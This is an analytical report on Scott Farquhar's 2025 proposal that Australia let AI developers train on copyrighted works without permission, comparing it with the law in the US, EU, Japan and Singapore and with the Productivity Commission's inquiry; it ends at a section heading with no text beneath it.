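# Scott Farquhar's case for letting AI train on copyrighted works in Australia

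## Farquhar's proposal and the Australian law it would change

Scott Farquhar co-founded Atlassian, a software company founded in Australia, and chairs the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body whose members include local start-ups and foreign companies such as Google and Microsoft. According to The Nightly's *Atlassian co-founder Scott Farquhar urges Australia to embrace AI* (2025), he stepped down as Atlassian's joint chief executive in September 2024 but kept a seat on the board. In a speech at the National Press Club in Canberra on 30 July 2025, he asked the attorney-general to urgently amend the Copyright Act so that companies could train AI models in Australia on copyrighted works without the owners' permission. Under exceptions of this kind, companies normally don't have to pay the owners either.

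Farquhar named two legal tools, neither of which Australia has. A text and data mining (TDM) exception lets people copy large amounts of material without the copyright owner's permission so that a computer can find patterns in it. Lawyers usually treat AI training as a form of such mining. Fair use, the American rule, allows copying for any purpose if a court finds it fair after weighing four factors. With a TDM exception, developers would know in advance that mining was lawful within the limits parliament set, whereas under fair use a judge would decide.

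### What the Copyright Act requires

To train a model, a developer gathers text, images or music into a dataset, and software uses it to adjust the model's internal numbers. This requires copying the works, at least temporarily. Under Australian law, only the copyright owner may reproduce a work or license others to do so, which means a developer needs a licence, usually for a fee, according to *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), a report by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser. The legal dispute is mostly about defences. A company could argue that training makes no copy in the legal sense, but Hannah Marshall, a lawyer interviewed in 7am's podcast episode *AI* (2025), said AI companies were not seriously pressing that point.

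Australia's main defence is fair dealing, which covers copying only if it is fair and done for a purpose listed in the Act. *What AI and copyright means for Australian data centre operators*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting as examples, and describes the general view that these purposes are too narrow for large-scale commercial training. CSIRO, the national science agency, told the Productivity Commission that it could not confidently rely on the research defence in AI projects because it was unsure how courts would judge fairness.

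Schools and government bodies can also use a statutory licence, which lets them copy material from almost any source for a set payment. The Copyright Agency, which manages these licences, says in its *Response to Productivity Commission interim report* (2025) that they are broad enough to allow AI-related work. Commercial developers have no equivalent. They can buy licences, use material that is out of copyright or openly licensed, or train their models outside Australia.

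The Act covers only what people do in Australia, so companies can legally avoid it by training elsewhere. If an American company copies a Melbourne novelist's book in a data centre in Virginia, whether the copying was lawful depends on American law, and the novelist has to sue there. Most training happens overseas. The Productivity Commission cites an estimate that in May 2025 the United States had just under three quarters of the world's computing power for AI, measured by the performance of graphics processors. All the countries outside the United States, China and the European Union had just under 7% between them. An Australian exception would not affect copying abroad, past or future. It would matter only to companies that might train in Australia if the law allowed it, and Farquhar's case depends on such companies existing.

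### The Press Club speech

Farquhar began his case on copyright by discussing data centres. *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar on Australia’s AI future and techno optimism* (2025), an edited text of his speech that the news site Startup Daily ran two days later, lists what companies such as Netflix, Amazon and Google consider when they choose a site. They look at the cost of building, the price and availability of power and water, the country's laws, the supply of skilled people, and access to advanced chips. He said Australia does well on all of these and could host data centres for the whole of Southeast Asia, whereas Singapore had put a moratorium on new ones because it was running out of power and land.

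That list includes a country's laws, so by Farquhar's account Australia was attractive under its existing law, and copyright reform was a way to an "even bigger opportunity". Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, has also said that Australia ranked second in the world in 2024 as a data centre destination, behind the United States.

Farquhar named three barriers to Australia gaining the larger opportunity. He put copyright first, though he conceded that this might seem "esoteric". The second was a shortage of electricians, air-conditioning technicians and other tradespeople, for which he proposed apprenticeships of six to twelve months. The third was sovereignty, meaning the wish of foreign customers to keep their data under their own laws.

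Farquhar said the law should change because Australia had become an "outlier". The United States and Europe had fair use or text and data mining exceptions, and two official Australian inquiries in the previous decade had recommended change. Being an outlier matters to investors only if the American and European rules permit commercial AI training, which was still in dispute in both places in mid-2025. The Copyright Agency, which represents writers, artists and publishers, called the international position "very unsettled". The inquiries show that Australian reformers wanted a more flexible law well before the current AI boom, but they provide no evidence about where AI companies invest.

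Farquhar said the law was therefore a barrier to companies "training or hosting their models in Australia", including Australian-born ones. Wright (2025), in *Digital embassies and a data centre hub for SEA*, reported him as saying that some local firms were looking at moving part of their training overseas for fear of lawsuits. That is the most concrete evidence in the speech, though he seems to have named no firm. In contrast, the Copyright Agency named two start-ups, Maincode and Sovereign Australia AI, that had announced plans to build Australian models from legally sourced content and to pay for it. Neither complained that copyright law was in the way, but announcing a model is easier than building a competitive one, so their plans are weak evidence that the law is not a barrier. The Productivity Commission also pointed to electricity costs and skilled labour, and concluded that removing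 the copyright barrier was potentially necessary for attracting training but not sufficient.

### Does copyright stop hosting?

Farquhar did not distinguish between training and hosting AI models, which the law treats very differently. A company that hosts a finished model stores the model's numbers on servers and uses them to answer requests. It does not need to bring the training data into the country. The Copyright Agency said that hosting data centres in Australia requires no copyright exception. The closest court test so far is English. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided in November 2025, the picture agency Getty lost its copyright claim over a model trained overseas and then brought into Britain, as Thomson Reuters' *On a collision course* recounts. An Australian court need not follow that ruling, but it gives little support to the view that hosting such a model is unlawful in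 itself.

Copyright does affect hosted models in limited ways. If a model reproduces a long passage from a novel for a user in Sydney, someone may have made an infringing copy there. Tools that fetch articles to answer a question also copy those articles. In June 2025 the Copyright Agency extended its annual business licence to let staff put news content into AI prompts, so it regards some everyday use as licensable. But these are running costs and legal risks for particular services, and they have not stopped companies from investing in data centres. Without any copyright change, OpenAI has committed A$7 billion to data centres in Western Sydney and Amazon Web Services has pledged A$20 billion, according to The Daily Aus' *Who's winning the AI copyright fight*. Farquhar's argument is therefore much stronger for training than for hosting.

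### Would owners still earn nothing?

Farquhar called the existing position "perverse". He said copyright holders "aren't seeing any more money" from the strict law and the country also misses out on the investment. That would be right if developers always responded to a licence requirement by going elsewhere and paying nobody, but some do pay. The Productivity Commission lists agreements between OpenAI and News Corp, between an unnamed developer and the book publisher HarperCollins, and between the audio company ElevenLabs and the music rights holders Merlin and Kobalt.

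The Commission also noticed that developers tend to seek a deal when the content sits behind a paywall or when they want their model to reproduce it word for word. This helps Farquhar's case, because much of the money may be for access and display, and the right to train may add little to the price. The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future*, which supports reform, suggests that companies would resist paying for training as such because buying an Australian licence would concede that a market for training data exists. On this account, the price would be no obstacle, but opponents could use the concession against the fair use defence in American courts. If the companies do think this way, a licence requirement earns Australian owners nothing from them at any price. However, going by the terms that the Commission summarised, Microsoft has bought rights to train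 on academic journals from Informa, and Meta has bought them for images from Shutterstock, which is evidence against this argument.

Farquhar returned to the point at a conference in June 2026, saying that to train in Australia he would have to make a deal with "every single recording artist in the entire world", as Mediaweek reported in *‘Receipt for robbery’*. The record industry's trade body, ARIA (2026), replied the same day that around 80% of the world's sound recordings could be licensed through four deals, one with each of the three major labels and one with Merlin for the independents.

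Recorded music was a bad example for Farquhar to use. The open web, such as blogs, forums, reviews and small business pages, would have been a better one. The Productivity Commission cites an estimate of more than 200 million active websites, many with owners who are hard to identify. Any single site is worth so little to a model that finding its owner would cost more than the licence. Farquhar's claim is close to true for these sites because hardly anyone is selling licences to them. But an exception that also covered news, books and music could remove income that owners have only just begun to receive.

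Tan's *Embrace AI or suffer* quotes Farquhar on "huge opportunities" for people who are good at making content "to sell in a totally new way". But if AI companies could copy creators' published work for free, it is hard to see what creators would sell them, apart from access to work behind a paywall.

### The billions and the $115 billion

Farquhar said that fixing copyright "could unlock billions of dollars of foreign investment into Australia". The published speech was edited, but the recording excerpted by 7am also has "billions of dollars" in the sentence about copyright. Farquhar offered no calculation for the figure, which is best read as his judgement of the market. He promised a Tech Council white paper before the government's economic roundtable in August, but in December the Productivity Commission reported that no economic modelling existed of how a copyright change would affect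 investment in AI training in Australia. The Commission quoted the speech at length, so it is unlikely to have missed a Tech Council model if there had been one to find.

The larger number in the speech has a traceable origin and measures something else. Farquhar said that if Australian businesses "simply adopted existing AI tools", the gain could reach $115 billion a year by 2030. The figure comes from a 2023 report by Microsoft and the Tech Council, summarised in Microsoft's *Generative AI could contribute $115 billion annually to Australia’s economy by 2030*. It is the top of a range that depends on how fast businesses take up the technology:

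| Pace of adoption | Estimated gain per year by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow | $45 billion |
| Medium | $75 billion |
| Fast | $115 billion |

Most of the gain, $30 billion to $80 billion, would come from automating routine tasks. Another $10 billion to $25 billion would come from helping people do their existing work, and $5 billion to $10 billion from new products and services. None of these categories covers building models in Australia, and an accountant in Perth gets the same help from a model trained in Texas.

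The $115 billion figure has critics even as an estimate of adoption. OpenAI used it in its policy blueprint for Australia, and Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, called the supporting evidence thin in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). Gal cited studies in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but the tools accounted for less than 5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by less than 1%. Those numbers date from mid-2025, and the tools have improved much since. The copyright amendment would barely change the total, whoever is right about the pace.

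### Digital embassies

To overcome the sovereignty barrier, Farquhar proposed "digital embassies", secure data centres in Australia that would hold another country's most important data and operate under that country's laws. A government in the region could use Australia's land and cheap power without submitting its records to Australian law. Capital Brief's *Silicon sovereignty* reports that he defended the idea again a few weeks later at the Tech Council's summit.

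If the client country's law governed everything inside the building, its copyright law would presumably apply there too. A country could then train AI on Australian books in Australia, but only if its own law had a generous enough copyright exception. InnovationAus' *‘Digital embassies’* described the concept as bypassing local laws like copyright, and Griffith, in *Scott Farquhar’s AI copyright dilemma*, asked whether foreign governments might use it to sidestep Australian copyright. Farquhar accepted that such centres would need no copyright amendment. In Wright's account, he still wanted the amendment because not every country or company would want an embassy.

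The comparison with real embassies fails here because they stand on the host country's territory and remain subject to its law, although police may not enter without consent. Anything done in a digital embassy would likewise be done in Australia, so parliament would have to pass a law exempting the building from the Copyright Act. This would hardly matter for storing a neighbouring country's tax records, but for training commercial models it would create the exception Farquhar wanted, available only to foreign clients.

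### The interview on 7.30

On 12 August 2025 Farquhar made his case to Sarah Ferguson on the ABC's current affairs program *7.30*. He went further than he had in his speech, saying that "all AI usage of mining or searching or going across data" was probably illegal in Australia, according to The Guardian's *Scott Farquhar thinks Australia should let AI train for free* (2025). Ferguson focused more on whether the practice was fair.

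Burrowes (2025) records in *Our new robot overlords need a better spokesman* that Ferguson asked Farquhar how he would explain to Australian artists that using their material without payment was not theft. Farquhar replied that the benefits of large language models outweighed "those issues". Ferguson asked whether he meant that the benefits outweighed the rights of individual Australian artists. Startup Daily's *Tech Council boss Scott Farquhar says it’s cool to lift Atlassian’s IP* (2025), which gives a fuller record, reports his answer that there were benefits to models training themselves "on the entire internet", and that "we have to work out what is fair use".

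Ferguson had asked about payment, but Farquhar instead weighed the models against the artists' complaint, as though paying would mean having no models. Griffith objected to the same either-or choice in the Press Club speech and proposed a reasonable fee. Marshall told 7am that nobody had explained why such well-funded companies could not buy licences. Farquhar could have cited the large number of small websites as a reason, but he did not.

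Farquhar judges whether training is fair by the song that comes out. If a person and an AI song creator together make something new to the world, he said, that is probably fair use, but copying an artist directly is not. He compared this to musicians who take inspiration from earlier musicians, and Ferguson pointed out that those musicians had at least bought the album. Her objection is to the copying done to train the AI, which is also where the Copyright Act applies.

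She then asked Farquhar whether he would have thought it fair if a new kind of business had taken Atlassian's intellectual property in the company's early days and paid him nothing. He said yes, if the use was "transformative", an American term for a use that gives copied material a new purpose or character. He said it would be "an issue" if someone had used it "to compete with me" directly, but using all the world's software to help people write better software would be fair.

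Farquhar offered a real rule and applied it to his own property, which is more than many advocates do. But the rule runs into trouble in a fairly ordinary case. Suppose a developer trains a coding model on all the world's software, including the code for Jira, Atlassian's project-tracking tool. A customer then uses the model to write a rival to Jira and sells it at half the price. Farquhar called this kind of training fair, yet the rival competes directly with Atlassian and was written with help from a model that learned in part from Atlassian's code.

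Whether Atlassian has a grievance depends on whether the law counts competition only from the developer that copied its code, or also from the developer's customers. If only the developer's own business counts, Atlassian can lose sales and have nobody to complain against, because the developer sells no project tracker and the customer copied nothing. If customers' products count too, the training becomes unfair when a customer launches a competing product, long after the copying. Developers could not know beforehand whether their training was lawful, since a general coding model will always help someone compete with someone else. The test could instead be whether the rival product reproduces a substantial part of Jira's code, but copyright law already forbids that. The rival would also remain free to offer the same features, because copyright protects the expression of ideas and not the ideas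 themselves.

Farquhar's word "directly" suggests he meant the copier's own business. On that reading, a songwriter is no better off than Atlassian when a music model has learned from every song on the internet and its users fill playlists with songs it generates. She is probably worse off, because Atlassian can keep most of its source code on its own servers, where others can't train on it, while a songwriter has to release a song to earn anything from it.

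Farquhar took the word from American law, which considers more than whether a use is transformative. Its four factors are the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. The US Supreme Court has twice called the market effect the most important. The Guardian quoted a warning from the US Copyright Office that a model's outputs can "dilute the market" for works like those it trained on, even when the outputs don't closely resemble any of those works. The cheap rival to Jira fits that description fairly well, and Farquhar's rule would allow it.

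## How the United States, the European Union, Japan and Singapore treat AI training

Farquhar told the Press Club that Australia's copyright laws were "out of sync with the rest of the world", as Capital Brief reported, but he named only the United States and Europe. The Productivity Commission covered Japan and Singapore in its survey of foreign laws, and opponents of an exception cite both as countries that changed the law and gained little. All four legal systems offer a route to commercial training that Australian law lacks. They differ over whether a copyright owner can refuse and whether a developer may use a pirated copy.

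### The United States

American judges apply the four fair use factors case by case, so a developer learns whether its copying was lawful only afterwards, in court. When Farquhar spoke, trial judges had issued three main rulings on AI training, all in the previous six months, and the rulings conflicted.

The ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* came first, in February 2025. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which carry no copyright. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it to match questions with passages. The contractor's drafters took many of the questions from headnotes, short summaries of legal points written by editors for Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. The judge found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defence. The purpose of the use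 and its market effect favoured Thomson Reuters, while the nature of the work and the amount copied favoured Ross, according to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training*.

Sag (2025) explains in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the judge also counted harm to a market for legal AI training data. Critics call this reasoning circular, because a developer needs a licence only if training is not fair use, so a court that counts the lost licence fee has assumed its answer. Two judges in San Francisco, who disagreed about almost everything else, both accepted that criticism in June 2025.

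In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was highly transformative and fair use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had bought millions of printed books, scanned them and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Alsup ruled that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. The authors feared a flood of competing books, and he compared their objection to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

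Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million pirated books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. It resolved claims about piracy after Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair, so it sets no price for training on a purchased copy, and Mills overstates its significance by calling it a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. The settlement also meant that no appeal court would review Alsup's reasoning.

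Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Meta had taken books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models, and it still won against thirteen authors. Chhabria said they had lost because they offered no real evidence of market harm, and that in many circumstances training without permission would be illegal. He thought their best argument would have been that a flood of books written with the model would dilute the market for theirs. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because no pupil can produce books on that scale.

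The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued the first appeal ruling on 29 September 2026, upholding the decision against Ross. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. Its advertisements compared the two products, and some law firms had switched.

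Mills reads the ruling as ending fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. That would cover much of publishing, since news and book publishers now sell such licences. But the court's summary of its holding rests on a narrower ground, direct competition for a similar purpose. Ross's engine only retrieved existing text, and the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* noted. Jahner (2026) writes in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the cases against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also involve more creative works and less direct competition.

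The Copyright Agency was therefore right in 2025 that the law Farquhar held up as a model was unsettled, and later rulings have only partly settled it. In Ross, an appeal court rejected fair use for a company that copied a competitor's work to build a rival product, which Farquhar also considered unfair. The ruling does not decide whether a company may train a general chatbot on novels and newspapers. A lawyer interviewed in 2026 by Thomson Reuters, which won the case, said the case law would take some time to settle. Farquhar claimed that Australian firms feared being sued, but under fair use they could still be sued, and they would have to pay for years of litigation to learn whether they had a defence.

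### The European Union

The EU gives developers a firmer rule through two exceptions for text and data mining in its 2019 copyright directive. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works they can lawfully access, including for profit, unless the owner has opted out by reserving the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. A common method is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should not access.

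Whether article 4 covers generative AI has been disputed, and the EU's highest court has yet to decide. In the court's first case on the subject, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher says Google used its articles to train the Gemini chatbot and to answer users. On 3 November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended leaving the training questions unanswered because nothing showed that Google had trained on these articles. He added that article 4 does, as a rule, permit training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). His opinion does not bind the judges, and he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

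In *EuGH-Gutachten*, Cornelißen (2026) sets out the limits Szpunar placed on this permission. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, may not break technical protections, and must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as an opt-out. He thought even a refusal in a website's written terms could count if current crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, can reliably interpret it.

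German courts have ruled on how articles 3 and 4 apply. A photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that compiled a huge dataset of links to images. REVERA reports that the first court accepted LAION's defence under article 3 and left article 4 open. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION, finding that an ordinary written refusal on a picture agency's website had not been machine-readable in 2021. Garrigues, a law firm, says the case raised the technical standard that owners' refusals must meet, and that the European Commission has consulted on clearer ways to signal refusal. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics. It held that article 4 did not cover copies that remain inside a finished model.

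Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting copyright opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, the copyright duty should apply wherever the training took place. A developer that trained a model in Sydney under a broad Australian exception would still be expected to respect European opt-outs if it offered the model in the EU.

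An opt-out is of little use to an owner who would lose too much by using it. Szpunar thought publishers had a strong bargaining position because chatbots need their news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that Google's bots collect pages for both its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may lose search traffic. He found that 18 of the 34 points in which Szpunar made claims about the market cited no source. His criticism is strongest for chatbots that fetch current articles. For training, Google offers a separate signal, Google-Extended, which doesn't affect a site's search ranking, and Szpunar accepted it as an opt-out. Neither blocking the bots nor using Google-Extended helps a writer whose work someone else has reposted on another site.

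### Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone use a work to the extent necessary, including commercially, if the purpose is not for a person to "enjoy" the thoughts or feelings the work expresses. Reading a novel for its story counts as enjoyment, but using a program to extract statistical patterns from it does not. The article lists data analysis as an example of a permitted use. It does not require lawful access to the work or let copyright owners opt out.

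Japan's exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature of the work and how it is used. Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained this limit in *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024). If a company sells a database organised for data analysis, a developer cannot copy it for training without paying, because that would destroy the database's market. The exception also does not apply if a developer trains a model partly to reproduce the creative expression of particular works, since users would then enjoy that expression. It can still cover training a model to imitate only a style, because copyright does not protect style.

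The Copyright Agency (2025) told the Productivity Commission that the Japanese exception was "more limited than is often stated". The agency has an interest in saying so, but the guidance supports its claim. Still, for most published works the Japanese rule gives developers far more freedom than article 4, because an author's objection alone does not stop the copying.

### Singapore

Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis". The term covers using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using a work as an example to improve how a program functions. The Act gives the example of training a program to recognise images. The Act allows commercial use, and copyright owners cannot opt out.

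The developer must have lawful access to the work, so it cannot get around a paywall. It may use the copy only to analyse the material or prepare it for analysis. It may share the copy only to check results or for joint research, so a company could not use this exception to build a library of novels and sell it to AI developers. If the source copy is itself infringing, the exception generally protects only a developer that did not know this. If the copy came from a blatantly pirate website, the developer must also have had no reasonable way of knowing.

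Singapore also bars copyright owners from using contracts to override the exception. A ban on AI training in a website's terms has no effect on copying the exception allows. Owners can still charge for access, for instance to a subscription archive.

### Three copies under five laws

Suppose a start-up trains a commercial language model on three sources. It buys a paperback novel and scans it, copies articles from a free news site that opts out of AI training in its robots.txt file, and downloads a book from a well-known pirate library. It has no licences and does all the copying and training in one country.

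| Law | Purchased novel | News site that has opted out | Pirated book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Almost certainly unlawful | Almost certainly unlawful | Unlawful |
| United States | Probably fair use | Uncertain | Unlawful to keep in a library; use for training disputed |
| European Union | Lawful unless the publisher has opted out | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Japan | Lawful | Usually lawful | Uncertain |
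| Singapore | Lawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful |

The Australian answers reflect how narrow the fair dealing purposes are.

The example of the purchased novel supports Farquhar most clearly, though European law supports him less than the table suggests. Penguin Random House and other publishers now print a refusal of text and data mining on their copyright pages. The directive requires a machine-readable notice only for online material, so a printed one may be enough for a paperback. If it is, European law treats many new novels as Australian law does. In the United States, Alsup's reasoning favours the start-up. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the novelist could still win if she had evidence of lost sales, particularly if she writes romances or spy stories that readers could easily replace with a model's output.

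American law gives the news site's opt-out no formal effect. The publisher would do better to show that it sells training licences, although courts disagree about whether that income counts. Breaking a digital lock separately violates American copyright law, and Mills reports that Canadian news publishers made such a claim against Anthropic in October 2026. A robots.txt file is a weak basis for that claim because it contains only a request, which bots can ignore. In Japan, the file alone would not defeat the exception, but it might if the publisher also had a record of selling its archive as data. In Singapore, the start-up probably has lawful access because the site is open to everyone, and a ban in the site's terms would be void.

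The two Californian rulings conflict on pirated books. Alsup treated building a pirated library as a wrong separate from training. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as part of the training they were used for, although he left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them. Japan's article 30-4 sets no condition on where a copy came from. In guidance that does not bind the courts, the Agency for Cultural Affairs tells developers not to collect data from sites they know to be pirate, and says that doing so could count against them if their model later produces infringing material.

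### Is Australia an outlier?

Farquhar was right that Australian law is stricter than the laws he named, and it is also stricter than those of Japan and Singapore. But he told *7.30* that there were benefits to training on "the entire internet", and European law lets any website owner refuse. An Australian exception modelled on the EU's article 4 would give developers less than he seemed to want, and one modelled on fair use would give them less certainty.

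Farquhar also exaggerated when he referred to "the rest of the world". Canada and New Zealand rely on fair dealing, as Australia does, and had no exception for commercial text and data mining when he spoke. Hong Kong was discussing one, but with what the Copyright Agency called a "licence override".

Britain, whose legal system is the closest to Australia's, has an exception that covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government consulted on four options, which Stephens lists in *Copyright and AI Training*: keeping the law unchanged, requiring licences in all cases, creating a broad exception, or creating an exception with an opt-out and transparency rules. It preferred the last, which resembled the European Union's article 4. Musicians, authors and publishers fought the plan, ministers began to doubt whether opt-outs could work in practice, and in 2026 the government dropped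 it without choosing a replacement.

Australia's stricter law would matter to Farquhar's argument only if it reduced investment there, and both sides use foreign examples loosely on this point. ARIA (2025) correctly pointed out that the United States attracted US$109.1 billion in AI investment in 2024 without a text and data mining exception, but American developers had fair use to rely on. The Copyright Agency observed that a company was building a data centre in Malaysia, which has no exception, just across the border from Singapore, which has one. Singapore is short of land and power, so the choice of site is weak evidence of how copyright law affects investment.

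Wolters Kluwer's *Australia's Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining* argues more convincingly that copyright is not the first thing developers consider when deciding where to train. If it were, they would have moved to Japan or Singapore years ago. Most stayed in the United States, where the law was less certain but the chips, capital and engineers were already in place.

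## The Productivity Commission's inquiry, from interim to final report

In December 2024, Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Productivity Commission to run five inquiries into raising Australia's productivity, including one on data and digital technology. The Commission sent out a questionnaire in May 2025 and published its interim report on 5 August, six days after Farquhar's speech. The report's options included a copyright exception for text and data mining. *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025), by the law firm Allens, says this option "echoed the ask by Scott Farquhar".

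The speech is unlikely to have prompted the option. Six days is very little time to add a policy option to a government report, and the interim report's pages on copyright did not mention Farquhar. BSA (2025), a software industry group, had already asked for such an exception on 6 June. Atlassian and the Tech Council also answered the questionnaire, and the Tech Council met the Commission, so Farquhar's side could have argued for an exception before he spoke. But the six responses that the Commission cited on copyright all came from creative or copyright bodies. Farquhar may have timed his speech for just before the report, since the Treasurer had told the Commission to publish in the middle of the year. The clearest sign of the speech is in the final report, where the Commission quoted it as an example of what AI developers were arguing.

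### The law reform reports of 2013 and 2016

The idea was also much older than the speech. In 2013 the Australian Law Reform Commission, which advises the government on changing the law, recommended that Australia permit data and text mining by adopting fair use, or by creating a new fair dealing exception if the government rejected fair use. The Productivity Commission quoted the Law Reform Commission's reasoning that mining is a "non-expressive" use, because a program that looks for patterns uses the information in a work, and copyright does not protect information.

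The Productivity Commission recommended fair use in its 2016 report. The government indicated in 2017 that it was not inclined to adopt fair use, and the Copyright Agency says that both Coalition and Labor governments have rejected it, partly because American fair use is so uncertain. Because fair use was apparently no longer an option, the Commission instead asked in 2025 about fair dealing, the law reformers' second choice.

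The reasoning from 2013 fits data mining for research better than it fits generative AI. A researcher who searches thousands of medical papers for drug side effects publishes a finding, and nobody reads it in place of the papers. A generative model produces text and music that people may use in place of the originals. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for more than 124,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, made this objection in its *Harnessing Data and Digital Technology Interim Report Response* (2025). It cited a study for the European Parliament by Nicola Lucchi, who called generative training "reproduction, not just analysis" because the model also encodes a work's style and structure. Copyright does not protect style, so that part of the objection is weak. The objection is stronger when a model has memorised passages, as the Munich court found OpenAI's models had done with song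 lyrics.

### What the interim report asked

The Commission listed three options for copyright: leave the law alone, make licensing easier (for instance through collecting societies), or add a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. The Commission asked for feedback on the options and recommended none of them. Its draft recommendations on AI were to look for gaps in existing law and pause a plan for mandatory rules on high-risk systems.

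Many readers mistakenly thought the Commission had proposed a copyright exception. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australian Productivity Commission proposes text data mining exception to copyright infringement* (2025) makes this mistake in its title, and Wolters Kluwer used the same verb in a headline. The Guardian's opinion piece *Australia’s potential surrender of creative content to tech giants for free* (2025) said the Commission had apparently "bought into" the technology companies' arguments. The Guardian's news report was more accurate, saying the Commission was "examining whether" to exempt technology firms. Even the Copyright Agency, which firmly opposes the exception, acknowledged in *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025) that the Commission had made no recommendations about copyright.

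The Commission was partly to blame for the confusion. It invited comment on "the proposal to amend the Copyright Act" and asked three sets of questions about the effects and design of an exception. It mentioned licensing only in brackets, in a general question about reform. Opponents could reasonably suspect that the Commission was leaning towards an exception, but it had in mind a narrower one than Farquhar wanted.

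| | Farquhar | Productivity Commission, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A TDM exception or fair use | A fair dealing exception for TDM |
| Fairness condition | Part of fair use, but not of a plain TDM exception | Each use would have to be fair in the circumstances |
| Effect on investment | Could "unlock billions of dollars" | Unclear whether training of large models would come to Australia |
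| Likely beneficiaries | Companies training or hosting models in Australia, foreign or local | Developers of smaller models, such as research institutions and medical technology firms |

The difference in who benefits weakens Farquhar's claim about investment. A hospital researcher who trains a small model to read scans needs far less computing power than a company building a general chatbot, so a law that mainly helped such researchers would not create demand for many new data centres.

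The fairness condition would also remove much of the certainty that a TDM exception is supposed to give developers. When someone copies a work for research or study, Australian courts already consider the purpose, the nature of the work, the effect on its market and how much the person copied. They also consider whether the person could have obtained the work within a reasonable time at an ordinary commercial price. The Commission did not say whether the same factors would apply to mining. If they did, a start-up that copied a novel could not be sure whether the price test referred to the paperback, which is easy to buy, or to a training licence, which may not be for sale. Until a court decided, the start-up would be in much the same position as an American developer relying on fair use. The Commission conceded in its final report that the exception could leave the law uncertain until courts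 had ruled, and suggested written criteria or official guidance to reduce the uncertainty.

### What the $116 billion measures

When the Commission launched the interim report, it estimated that within ten years AI would probably make the Australian economy more than $116 billion larger. It did not use the figure in its discussion of copyright, and it set out the calculation in an appendix. APRA AMCOS was therefore wrong to call the figure a "central justification" for the copyright exception and to complain that the Commission had not explained how it was calculated.

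The Commission started from work by the economist Daron Acemoglu. He had estimated that AI would raise multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by only 0.53% in ten years. The Commission kept his method and changed two inputs:

1. AI can help with about 20% of tasks. Acemoglu assumed that using it would be profitable for 23% of those. The Commission assumed 70%, because computing costs were falling and firms could buy ready-made tools. That puts 14% of economic activity within AI's reach.
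2. Acemoglu estimated a gain of 11.5% on the affected work. The Commission raised this to 16.4%, on the ground that AI often saves equipment and office space as well as labour.
3. Multiplying 14% by 16.4% gives a productivity gain of about 2.3%.
4. Dividing that by 0.53, labour's share of national income, gives a rise of about 4.3% in output per worker.
5. A rise of 4.3% in an economy of $2.67 trillion is worth about $116 billion a year, or $4,300 per person.

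None of these inputs depends on where a company trains its models or on what copyright law allows. The Commission said it could not directly estimate the effect of its AI reforms. The figure, like Farquhar's separately calculated $115 billion, is an estimate of what Australia gains from using AI.

The Australian Writers' Guild and other screen guilds complained that claims about AI's benefits "are rarely interrogated or put to any evidence", and cited Acemoglu as a more careful guide. The Commission did consider Acemoglu's estimate, but made two changes that both raised it, to more than four times the original. It also relied on studies of AI models far weaker than today's, so the figure could well be too low. APRA AMCOS made the better criticism that the interim report did not estimate the costs to Australia's $67 billion creative industries. Without that estimate, even a large benefit from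 AI in general is little help in deciding whether to change copyright.

### Who got a hearing

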